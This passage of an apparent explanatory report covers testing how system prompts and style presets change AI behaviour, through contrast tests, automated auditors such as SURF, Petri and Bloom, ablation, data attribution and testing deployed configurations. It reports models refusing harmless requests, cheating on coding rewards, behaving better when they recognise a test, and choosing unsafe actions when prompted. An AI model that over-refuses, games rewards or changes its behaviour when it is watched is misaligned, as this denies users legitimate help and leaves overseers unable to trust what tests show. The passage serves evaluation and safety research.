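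|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| Standard penalty on change | 40.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 39.1% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The standard penalty discourages change under the training prompt as well, so it also blocked most of the improvement in coding. The persona-preserving penalty allowed most of that improvement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this second penalty stopped cheating even under the training prompt because, in reinforcement learning, a model must find an exploit by chance before rewards can reinforce it, and the penalty made finding one less likely.

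OpenAI could in principle have used such a penalty to confine mentions of goblins to the Nerdy personality. But the penalty compares the model with its own earlier behaviour, so it would have preserved any mentions already in the default persona. The researchers tested it only on small models, and ChatGPT's training has many more stages.

Developers also want some traits to spread. OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in one domain improved a model's behaviour in seemingly unrelated domains. A penalty strong enough to stop every kind of spread would also prevent that benefit, so a developer has to choose which training to confine.

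Inoculation prompting usually confines a harmful habit to a plain English prompt, which a user can type to bring the habit back. Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with an invented token that users cannot type. In a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, misaligned answers under the old English prompt fell from 32% to 0.1%. The harmful behaviour was still in the weights, and the method failed for flattery and harassment.

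Confining a habit to one prompt can also make it harder to find. With the persona-preserving penalty, the Llama model trained as a homunculus gave harmful answers 61.1% of the time under the homunculus prompt and 2.4% under others. Without the penalty, the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%, so a tester using ordinary prompts would have noticed the problem far more easily.

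## Detecting and tracing the effect

If a model shows a habit only under one prompt, tests without that prompt will miss it. A developer who suspects that a style constraint brings in unwanted content can compare outputs with and without the constraint, then test individual lines to find which words matter. Anyone who can set the model's system prompt can do this. Finding the training data that taught the model to link the constraint with that content usually requires access to the data, which few companies publish.

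### The contrast test

A *contrast test* runs the same requests with and without a style constraint and compares the outputs. Suppose a company wants to know whether a "sarcastic" preset makes its assistant dismiss serious symptoms. A careful test would have these steps:

1. Before running anything, the tester writes down which kinds of content to count.
2. The tester collects several hundred realistic requests, none of which asks for that content.
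3. The model receives every request, word for word, in three conditions: with no added style constraint, with the sarcastic preset, and with a neutral text as long as the preset.
4. The tester samples several answers to each request in each condition, using the same model version and settings.
5. Scorers read the answers in random order, without knowing which condition produced them.
6. The tester compares the rates, using a stricter threshold if the test counted many kinds of content.

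The test includes neutral text because any text before a question can change the answer. Murray and colleagues found that even unrelated exchanges made Tülu 3 less likely to deny true facts. A tester who compared the preset only with an empty system prompt might blame sarcasm for a change that any paragraph would have caused. Several neutral texts are safer than one because a single text may have associations of its own, as with Linnea, the librarian who was meant to be a control but refused to write code.

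The stricter threshold guards against differences that arise by chance. A tester who compares 50 unrelated kinds of content at the usual 5% significance level has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the level by 50, to 0.1%, lowers that chance to below 5%. Alternatively, the tester can look for differences in half of the requests and test them on the other half.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for such a study, although it examined unsanctioned actions and not style. The researchers registered their plan in advance, varied 12 features of the test situation across 11 environments, and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. They also took steps against circular analysis, which means using the same data to choose and test a hypothesis.

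### Sample size

If some content appears in a share $p$ of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent answers is $1-(1-p)^n$. For that chance to reach 95%, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers, the formula gives 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 answers. Dividing three by the rate gives nearly the same result and is easier to remember. A tester who finds nothing in 2,995 answers can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A product that gives a million answers a day could still show the behaviour in hundreds of them.

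Showing that a style constraint changes a rate can take many more samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 23,500 answers in each condition. About 170 pictures in each condition would be enough to detect the much larger effect in the earlier example, where "cartoon" raised the chance of a weapon from 2.45% to 9.6%.

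These figures assume independent answers, but repeated answers to one request tend to resemble each other. Suppose one request in 1,000 always brings out the content and the others never do. A tester who samples 30 answers to each of 100 requests has 3,000 answers but less than a 10% chance of including a request that brings out the content. Adding requests is usually better than sampling the same ones more often.

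Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each request is to produce a given behaviour, then use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the risk across far more requests than they tried.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has preliminary results from a method that makes rare behaviour more frequent during a test. The method compares a model's predictions before and after post-training and exaggerates the difference. In principle, a tester could do the same with predictions made with and without a style constraint, much as guidance does in image generators. This could reveal what kind of content to look for, but the tester would still have to measure how often that content appears without the exaggeration.

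### Judges that react to style

Testers usually have another language model score thousands of answers. Even if they don't tell this judge which instructions produced an answer, the style is still visible in the text. A judge that is biased against sarcasm may rate harmless sarcastic answers as harmful.

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of judges that rate scientific ideas, measures this problem by rewriting an idea without changing its substance. In slightly simplified notation, the error is

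$$\Delta = J(\text{rewritten}) - J(\text{original})$$

where $J$ is the judge's score. A judge unaffected by style would give a difference close to zero.

Many judges fall well short of that. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. Four of the models strongly favoured the formatted version, choosing it 73% to 97% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. Two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average. The human sample was small, but the gap suggests that the judges were responding to more than readability.

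Minor changes of style can also make safety judges pass substantially more unsafe text, according to earlier studies cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). A cheerful preset might therefore seem safer than the default only because its tone misleads the judge.

A tester can correct for this by rewriting the default answers in the preset's style, with their content unchanged, and having the judge score those too. Suppose the judge gives an average harm score of 2.0 to the default answers, 3.5 to the same answers rewritten sarcastically, and 4.0 to the answers the sarcastic preset produced. The sarcastic style accounts for 1.5 points of the 2.0-point increase, and only the other 0.5 can come from a change in content. People should check a sample of the rewritten answers, because the model that rewrites them may also change their content.

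Precise scoring questions also help. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) replaced broad descriptions of harm with series of yes-or-no questions. Their first self-harm judge had flagged advice to put ice on the skin. People labeled the answers, and a language model revised the questions until the judge's decisions consistently matched the labels.

### Word counts in live traffic

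Counting words requires no judge. A developer can count how often each word appears per thousand answers, compare the rates with those of the previous model version, and then break them down by preset. OpenAI's goblin investigation began with word counts, and the goblin habit had not stood out in the company's usual evaluations or training metrics.

Live traffic provides much larger samples than a test can. A word that appears in 1 in 10,000 answers will turn up about 100 times in a million answers, and chance will rarely move that count by more than about 20. But a preset that produces only 2.5% of the answers would account for two or three of those appearances, so rare presets need to be tracked for longer.

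Users of different presets may ask different questions, so the developer should confirm any difference with a contrast test. Raw counts also include legitimate uses of a word, and they cover only the words someone thought to check. To avoid having to choose words in advance, a developer could rank all words by how much more often they appear under each preset than under the others.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach from words to concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a language model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as mentions of dogs. Jiang and colleagues ran two collections of text through one model, recorded which features each document activated, and listed the features whose frequency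 differed most between the collections.

The researchers tested the method on answers that a model had written in different tones. The features it listed scored 0.8 for similarity to the known differences, on a scale where 1 meant the same and 0.5 meant related. The method also found larger differences between models than a language model did when asked to describe them, and it cost between an eighth and half as much.

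In one contrast test, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 coding problems with and without a one-line system prompt telling it that it was being evaluated. With the prompt, structured thinking became more frequent by 19 percentage points and formal definitions in an academic tone by 18, although the prompt included no instruction to use either.

The method can count only concepts that its autoencoder has learned and someone has labelled. About 4,000 of the autoencoder's 65,536 features had no labels, possibly because Goodfire, which built the autoencoder, had removed many harmful ones. A tester using this version to look for extremist content could therefore miss it.

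### SURF

A contrast test also depends on which requests it uses, and a tester may not think of the ones that cause failures. Murray and colleagues built SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to search for such requests. The tester supplies a rubric describing a failure, such as contradicting users who are right. SURF also needs a large pool of attributes, which are short descriptions of prompts, such as "asks for a yes-or-no answer". Murray and colleagues took theirs from Tülu 3's training prompts.

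SURF then repeats these steps:

1. It samples up to five attributes at a time, and a language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. A round typically produces 360 prompts.
2. The model under test answers each prompt.
3. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. Scores above 70 mean a clear failure.
4. The highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far stay in a *replay buffer*.
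5. SURF recalculates the weight of each attribute, and attributes with higher weights are more likely to appear in the next round.

The weight of an attribute $a$ is the sum of the scores of the buffered prompts that have it:

$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j \,\mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of prompt $j$, $A_j$ is its set of attributes, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the attribute is in the set and zero otherwise. Suppose the buffer contains a formal history question that scored 90, a formal yes-or-no question that scored 80, and a question about cars that scored 30. "Formal" gets a weight of 170, "history" 90, "yes-or-no" 80, and "cars" 30. SURF then draws "formal" 46% of the time, so the next round will contain many more formal prompts.

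In the first round, all attributes are equally likely. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 separate searches of 20 rounds each, because different searches settled on different kinds of failure. At 360 prompts a round, that is up to 108,000 prompts for one rubric.

#### Results on leading models

Murray and colleagues searched for five failures: refusing harmless requests, analysing a problem while ignoring the user's distress, wrongly contradicting users, writing unnecessary code, and using irrelevant maths. The table shows the percentage of the 75 final prompts for each model and failure that led to a violation. Tülu 3 dates from 2024. The other models date from late 2025, and the companies that made them have since released newer ones.

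| Model | Refusal | Analysis | Contradiction | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 12 | 52 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 91 | 39 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 39 | 9 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 63 | 23 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 88 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 60 | 13 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 100 | 85 | 47 | 13 |

SURF keeps the worst prompts it can find, so these scores are not failure rates in ordinary use. A score of 100 for refusals means the search ended with 75 harmless prompts that the model refused. Sonnet, for example, refused to write a routine function for a shopping site, apparently because the request mentioned vouchers and invoices. The low scores for maths could mean models rarely make this mistake or that SURF is bad at finding it.

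A search that keeps high-scoring prompts will also keep some that caused a failure only by luck. Murray and colleagues therefore took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each 20 times without changing its substance, and sampled 100 answers to every version. Except in maths, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. Most of the failures therefore did not depend on a particular phrase or a single sampled answer.

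To test a style constraint with SURF, a tester could run it once with the constraint and once without. The two searches would end with different prompts, so for a proper contrast test, the tester should then send every prompt from both searches to both configurations and sample new answers.

SURF has two main limits. It tests only single replies, so it would miss a persona that turns hostile after ten exchanges. It also finds only failures the tester described in advance. A tester who wrote a rubric about violence would not discover that the preset had made the model sexist.

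### Other automated auditors

Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, tests models in longer conversations. A short "seed" instruction describes a situation, and an auditor model creates it by playing the user and simulating any tools. A judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version with 181 seeds. With two auditors and three judges, each tested model received 1,086 scores on every trait.

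A model may recognise such a conversation as a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter that sends back implausible messages for rewriting. In the median Claude model, these changes cut signs of test awareness by 47%. Some models then took fewer unrequested actions, apparently because opportunities for misbehaviour were harder to notice in the more realistic scenarios.

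Petri's auditors can explore broadly, whereas Bloom, another tool from the same group, measures one chosen behaviour. Given a description of the behaviour, it writes scenarios, runs them and scores the results. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with ten system prompts, each of which gave the model a quirk. They ran 50 conversations with each prompt and 50 without it. Bloom distinguished the two sets for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the model showed about as often without the prompt.

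This is good evidence that Bloom can detect behaviour that a system prompt was written to produce. A side effect that appears in 1% of answers would be much harder to detect, since 50 conversations would miss it about 60% of the time. Bloom also adapts its conversations to the model's replies, so the requests may differ between conditions. A contrast test should therefore use Bloom's setting for fixed, single-message requests.

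Scores also depend on which models conduct the conversations and judge them. For a quirk of growing increasingly peppy, the scores of the quirky and ordinary models differed by only one point when GPT-5 conducted the conversations, compared with about six points when other models did. Among the judges, Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, while GPT-5 often gave the same transcript different scores.

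Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains models to write realistic prompts that bring out a described behaviour, and calculates a lower bound on how often and how strongly the tested model's answers fit the description. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page that features the lab, summarises its work on "pathological behaviors". A lower bound can show that a problem has at least a certain frequency, but a low one does not show that the model is safe.

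Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce also produced *WeirdChat*, a public catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six open-weight models. They sampled many answers to estimate how often each pattern occurs, and the rates run from about 1% to nearly every answer. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about sacrificing a passenger in a lifeboat. The question had labelled sections with bullet points, so either its layout or its topic might be the cue. The researchers do not yet know the cause, but a tester could start by asking the same question in an ordinary paragraph.

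### Removing instructions one at a time

Once a contrast test has found a difference, *ablation* can narrow down its cause. The tester removes one line of the system prompt, repeats the requests and checks whether the content in question appears less often, as xAI did with Grok's instructions. Replacing the line with a neutral one of similar length is better than deleting it, because deletion also shortens the prompt.

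Testing one line at a time can fail when lines work together. The table shows what a tester would find by adding single lines to a neutral prompt or removing single lines from the full one.

| What brings out the content | Adding one line | Removing one line |
|---|---|---|
| Line A | finds A | finds A |
| A and B together | finds nothing | finds A and B |
| Either A or B | finds A and B | finds nothing |
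| Any two of A, B and C | finds nothing | finds nothing |

Suppose a prompt asks for an edgy tone, short replies and slang, and any two of these instructions are enough to make the model draw on hostile forum posts. A tester who tried each instruction alone would see no hostility, and if they then removed one instruction at a time from the full prompt, the replies would still be hostile. The tester would wrongly conclude that none of the three instructions contributes.

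Testing every combination solves the problem but soon becomes impractical, because ten lines have 1,024 combinations. A cheaper method is to include each line at random in half of the runs and fit a regression that allows for pairs:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_A A + \beta_B B + \beta_{AB} AB$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the content appears, and $A$ and $B$ each equal one when the corresponding line is present and zero when it is absent. The coefficient $\beta_{AB}$ measures the effect of having both lines together beyond their separate effects. Ten lines have only 45 pairs, and every run provides evidence about all of them.

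In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for categories of ordinary requests that led seven models to break rules of good character. They found that a question about future technology was far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy when it was in Chinese and also asked for a sequential list. A tester who varied only the language or only the format could underestimate the problem.

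The exact wording of a line can matter as much as its meaning. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to confirm a simple sum, 20 times per wording. The model wrongly said no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Putting brackets around "2+5" in the question "Is 2+5=7?" cut the rate of wrong answers from 100% to zero. A tester should therefore try several paraphrases of a suspect line before attributing an effect to its meaning.

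### From an answer to the training data

Ablation can show that a line brings out some content, but not where the model learned the link. Murray and colleagues' second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), starts from a failed answer, looks for similar answers in the training data, and checks what their prompts have in common.

To prepare the training data, TURF first uses a language model to list ten attributes of each prompt and ten of each answer. It then converts the attributes into embeddings and groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same attribute.

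Suppose a user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in at most ten words and without code, and the model replies with a long program. One judge describes the answer in ten attributes without seeing the rubric. This stops it from simply writing that the model disobeyed. A second judge, which does see the rubric, picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure, such as "provides extensive code examples". For each of these, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data and counts which prompt clusters they came with:

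$$h(c) = \text{number of the 1,000 matches whose prompts have an attribute in cluster } c$$

TURF then looks up the attributes of the failed prompt and treats the one whose cluster has the highest count as the suspected trigger. In the mergesort case, the count was 847 for prompts that mention a programming concept and three for prompts in Korean. For Tülu 3's habit of answering elaborate language with code, the cluster for formal and elaborate vocabulary had a count of 831.

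A high count can mislead because it does not account for how common a cluster is. If nearly all training prompts are in English, "written in English" will score highly for almost any failure. A tester can check this by counting the same clusters in 1,000 random examples. A low count can also mislead. Tülu 3's claim that Ai2 had made other companies' models had only 212 hits because so few training examples were about the model's identity.

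A strong match is only a correlation, so the next step is to change the suspected data and retrain the model, as Murray and colleagues did for two of Tülu 3's habits. They traced failures only to example answers. A habit created by rewards would need a different method, such as OpenAI's audit of its goblin rewards. Applying TURF to pretraining data would also be much more expensive, because a language model would have to describe every document.

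Jiang and colleagues instead worked from the data to the model. They used their autoencoder to look for unexpected pairs of features in 10,000 of Tülu 3's training examples and found that maths, lists and LaTeX in prompts were correlated with "hope" in answers. This led them to the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model searching the same data for correlations had not found it.

The researchers then wrote new prompts to see which features mattered. Tülu 3 used the phrase most when a problem had several parts and featured a character, sometimes even if the problem was about coding. Searching the data first doesn't require anyone to have seen a failure. But most odd correlations in a dataset will probably have no noticeable effect, so someone has to choose which ones to test.

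### Tracing pictures to training images

In data attribution for image models, a training image influenced a generated picture if the model could not have made the picture as well without that image. Testing this counterfactual directly would mean retraining the model without different sets of images, which would take far too much computation.

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, build on a shortcut called attribution by unlearning. It adjusts the model so that it forgets the generated picture, then measures which training images it has become worse at reproducing:

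$$\tau(\hat{z}, z) = \mathcal{L}(z, \theta_{-\hat{z}}) - \mathcal{L}(z, \theta_0)$$

Here $\hat{z}$ is the generated picture with its caption, $z$ is a training image with its caption, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error on that training image. $\theta_0$ are the original weights, and $\theta_{-\hat{z}}$ are the weights after the model forgets $\hat{z}$. A large increase in error suggests that the training image helped to produce the picture.

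This method takes two hours per picture for a model trained on only 100,000 images. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the slow method's rankings of training images, using its results for 5,000 generated pictures. The new method takes a few seconds per picture and also works for Stable Diffusion, which has a much larger training set.

They checked the results on the smaller model by removing up to 4,000 of the most influential images, retraining it and measuring how much worse it became at making the picture. Retraining Stable Diffusion repeatedly would have taken too much computation, so they could show only that the fast method predicted the slow method's rankings. The evidence is therefore weaker for Stable Diffusion, where it would be most useful.

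A tester studying style constraints usually wants to trace one part of a picture. If a cartoon of a man at a desk contains a gun, the training images that most influenced the whole picture may have taught the model only its bold outlines. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) traces a single concept. In one test, a model trained on coloured shapes, but no red triangles, drew new combinations. The test checked whether the training images ranked highest for a concept, such as red, contained that concept.

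With such a tool, a tester could trace the guns in pictures made with and without the word "cartoon". If the guns in the cartoons traced mostly to editorial cartoons, and those in the other pictures to news photographs, that would support the mixture account. If both traced to the same photographs, the style would probably not be the source. Where a language model processes the request, the tester could also decode the text stage, as Park and colleagues did, to see whether the gun was present before image generation began.

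All of these methods need the training images. Even *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), which works without access to the model, compares small patches of a generated picture with patches of training images. Testers can trace pictures from models trained on public collections, such as the early versions of Stable Diffusion, but only the developer can trace pictures from a product whose training images are private.

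## Testing the product as deployed

A company that cannot trace an unwanted association to its training data can still check whether its product shows it. But as Gringras (2026) points out in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, most published safety tests send questions straight to a model, without the instructions and software that a product puts around it. The argument for testing what users meet runs as follows:

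1. A model's behaviour depends on its configuration, meaning the system prompt, presets, tools and filters around it.
2. Some of the differences between configurations matter for safety or fairness.
3. Tests of the default configuration do not reliably predict those differences.
4. Developers therefore need to test the deployed configuration.

### The size of the differences

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports safety tests that the company ran through its programming interface with no system prompt, then repeated on claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, with the production prompt or a near-final version of it. The table shows how often each model's answer to a harmful request did not help with the harm.

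| Model | No system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Fable 5.1's failure rate fell from 5.33% without a system prompt to 0.47% on claude.ai, a factor of about 11, while Opus 5's fell by a factor of only 2.5. Fable 5.1 went from last of the four models to nearly tied for first. Someone choosing the safest model for a chatbot could therefore pick a different one depending on which of the two results they used.

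Other changes to the configuration have much smaller effects on average. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, using direct requests and three scaffolds, which are programs that manage how a model works through a task. With two of the scaffolds, the average safety score stayed within two percentage points of the score for direct requests. Across the whole study, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the benchmark explained 15.1%. A developer could reasonably conclude that testing the model once is enough.

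A product usually runs on one model, and an average across six models may not reflect how that one behaves. The third scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers. On a test of sycophancy, it changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

Some of map-reduce's effects were artefacts of the tests, because the scaffold usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing the questions to the model's copies. On two other benchmarks, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the lost safety score for four of five models. Few users send a chatbot multiple-choice questions, so that part of the loss may not occur in real products.

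### Harm and taste

Some differences between configurations clearly matter. In Anthropic's long test conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of those run without a system prompt and 100% of those run on claude.ai.

A sceptic might reply that style constraints are different because they mostly affect matters of taste. When a style constraint does cause harm, the instruction often describes the harmful behaviour, so a careful reader could find the problem in the prompt.

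Reading the prompt takes little effort and should come first. It might well have stopped the instruction that gave Grok permission to offend. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of system prompts collected by users, also recommends automated checks for outdated references and contradictory instructions.

Some instructions look harmless but have effects that few readers would predict. A reviewer would probably have approved Park and colleagues' fairness instruction, which increased bias, and the biography of Linnea, the librarian who sometimes refused to code.

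### Predicting from the default configuration

The third premise faces a more technical objection. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used signal detection theory to separate two reasons why a model might refuse more harmful requests. It might be better at recognising them, or it might simply refuse more requests of every kind. The two measures are

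$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and $F$ is the share of safe requests it refuses. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the model distinguishes unsafe from safe requests better, and a lower $c$ means it refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight types of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. After accounting for the other factors, the type of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in $c$ but only 8% of the variation in $d'$. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The average value of $c$ was 0.302 when the prompt stressed refusing and 0.553 when it stressed answering.

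Suppose, for example, that $d'$ is 2.35 under both prompts. The model would refuse 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under the first, and 73% and 4% under the second.

Even if system prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses, so that a developer could measure $d'$ once and reuse it, the developer would still have to run each new prompt to find out how much more or less readily the model refuses. The study also covered prompts about safety priorities rather than style, and it tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each. Refusal rates leave out much of what a style can change, such as who appears in a picture.

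Another possible defence of testing the model alone is that its scores could serve as a cautious lower limit for the product's, since Anthropic's models did worse without a system prompt. This works only if the product's instructions make the model safer, as Anthropic's safety instructions did. Even then, the limit did not hold for every kind of failure. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless test requests without a system prompt, but refused 0.34% of them on claude.ai.

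An instruction can also make behaviour much worse. In *History Anchors* (2026), four leading models made no unsafe choices in 100 scenarios under a neutral prompt, although each scenario began with a record of harmful steps. When researchers added one sentence asking the models to stay consistent with that record, they chose unsafe actions 91% to 98% of the time. The models were largely following the instruction, so the change does not reflect a latent association, but testing only with the neutral prompt would have missed it.

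The evidence supports testing AI products as deployed. Developers should also test the underlying model, because other companies may run it with their own prompts.

### The cost of testing every configuration

A product with several settings can have more configurations than is practical to test. Suppose a chatbot offers eight personas, three output formats and 40 languages, and can run with or without tools. That gives 8 × 3 × 40 × 2 = 1,920 configurations. Sampling 3,000 answers from a configuration gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 answers. Doing this for every configuration takes 5.76 million answers.

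Software testers often reduce such numbers by covering every pair of settings instead of every combination. Each persona must be tested with each language, which takes at least 8 × 40 = 320 configurations. Those 320 can also cover every other pair of settings. A tester can number the personas and languages, then add the two numbers for each configuration. The remainder after dividing the sum by three determines the format, and tools are on if the sum is odd and off if it is even.

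The table compares the full test with two smaller ones. The costs assume that producing and scoring an answer costs one US cent.

| Test | Configurations | Answers per configuration | Total answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,920 | 3,000 | 5,760,000 | $57,600 |
| Every pair | 320 | 3,000 | 960,000 | $9,600 |
| Every pair, fewer answers | 320 | 75 | 24,000 | $240 |

Testing every pair of settings at least once takes one-sixth of the work of testing every full combination. It would include risky pairs such as the one Rahn and colleagues found, Chinese combined with a request for a list.

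The test can miss a fault that appears only when three particular settings are combined. There are 960 combinations of persona, language and format, and the 320 configurations include only a third of them. If the sarcastic persona dismissed serious symptoms only when answering in Korean and in a table, the test would probably not include that combination.

The smallest test still collects 3,000 answers for each persona, because each persona appears in 40 configurations with 75 answers each. It is therefore good at finding a fault that a persona shows in every language. If the fault occurred in only one language, at a rate of 1 in 1,000 answers, the 75 answers for that persona and language would have about a 7% chance of including it.

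Even the full test is affordable for a large developer. Repeating it for each new model and prompt, running long conversations, and having people check the results cost more. If a tester compared all 1,920 configurations with the default at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 96 false alarms for each kind of content. Cost is therefore a good reason to choose configurations carefully, but a weak reason to test only the default.

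### A workable order

Developers should first test the presets they ship, because most users encounter these and there are usually only a few. The tests should use the exact production text and every underlying model the product may switch to. This first round should also include rarely used presets, as ChatGPT's Nerdy personality showed. Some test conversations should be long, because personas can weaken or drift over many turns.

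The next settings to test are those furthest from the default, including unusual combinations of presets. Developers with access to the model's activations can find them by measuring a distance like the one Zhao and colleagues measured. Others can send a few hundred neutral requests under each setting and see which settings produce answers that differ most from the default ones.

A persona's distance from the default is useful only for deciding what to examine, because it does not measure harm. A persona close to the default may still give bad advice.

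After that, developers should retest whenever they change the prompt or the model. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude Code, its coding tool, less wordy. Combined with other changes to the prompt, the instruction made the tool's code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

Two other faults arose at around the same time, and Anthropic's tests and internal use did not at first reproduce the problems that users reported. According to InfoQ (2026), the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality, and staff were not using the same versions of the tool as the public. A test needs many answers to detect a small drop. For example, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% in the share of tasks solved takes about 2,900 independent answers with each prompt.

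Anthropic has since promised to test each model more broadly whenever it changes the system prompt, release changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version. *Configuration, Not Conscience* recommends that developers keep numbered versions of their prompts and rerun a fixed set of tests after each change. A change to other software introduced the outdated instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts, so tests should rerun automatically whenever the text the model receives changes for any reason.

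### Comparing the remedies

If a test finds a problem, the developer can change the instruction, the model or the training data, or remove the preset, but none of these is a complete fix.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instruction | The cue in this preset | The association, which another prompt may bring out |
| Add a prohibition | How often the named content appears | The association, and related content that nobody named |
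| Retrain the model | The weights, for every product that uses the new version | Possibly the behaviour, under prompts unlike those in the new training |
| Filter the training data | What later models learn | Models already in use, and examples the filter missed |
| Withdraw the preset | Whether users can select the style | The association, and any habit that has spread to other settings |

When one phrase causes the problem, rewording it is a sensible first choice. If the word "cartoon" makes weapons appear in the output, a developer might ask for bold outlines and flat colours instead. The new wording also needs a contrast test because it may have associations of its own.

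A prohibition is just as quick but narrower. An image generator told not to draw weapons could still draw the coffins and politicians that also appear in editorial cartoons. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) argues that a safety instruction in a prompt mainly affects whether a model refuses and has little effect on how it processes the content. On this view, such instructions work on ordinary requests but fail more easily when someone tries to defeat them. The study did not compare them with methods that change the model's activations directly, so it does not establish that those methods have more effect on that processing.

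Lists of "don't do X" instructions can also lower the quality of the latest models' work, according to a warning in Willison's notes on a recorded conversation about Claude Code. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt and now tries to steer its newest models with context instead of hard rules. Both reports favour rewording over prohibition where either would work, although short bans on serious harm may still be worth a small loss of quality.

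Retraining can change a model's behavior even for customers who write their own prompts, while changing one product's prompt affects only that product. But retraining is slower and may not work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported that they had become worse at handling some discussions of suicide and self-harm and needed improvement in some areas of child safety. It said that changes to the claude.ai prompt had largely dealt with these problems and that it was working on them in training for later models.

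In the long conversations about child safety without a system prompt, Fable 5 scored 88% and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 84%, a difference within the margin of error. On that test, training had not yet removed the need for the system prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that after later training on harmless data, a model can still behave badly under a particular prompt, so a retrained model needs testing under the prompt that caused the original problem.

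Filtering the training data is the most direct way to prevent a problem, but it works only if the developer knows which data to remove. OpenAI's filter for creature words came too late for GPT-5.5. A broad filter may also remove useful data. An image generator trained without editorial cartoons would draw fewer unwanted weapons but also be worse at political satire.

Withdrawing the preset is the quickest way to protect its users and makes sense while the developer looks for the cause. It works less well if users can type the same instruction themselves. If the fault is serious, the developer could withdraw the preset immediately, restore it with tested wording, and correct the data or rewards before training the next model.

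### Official rules and guidance

The most specific official text is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter applies to providers of the most capable models, those with what EU law calls systemic risk. Under the Code, companies that sign it have to

- evaluate a model in ways that match its expected use, for example with equivalent tools and scaffolding
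- give the system prompt to the EU's AI Office in a report on the model
- monitor the model as part of their own products after release
- update the report if changes in the model, or in how products use it, seriously undermine their reasons for judging its risks acceptable.

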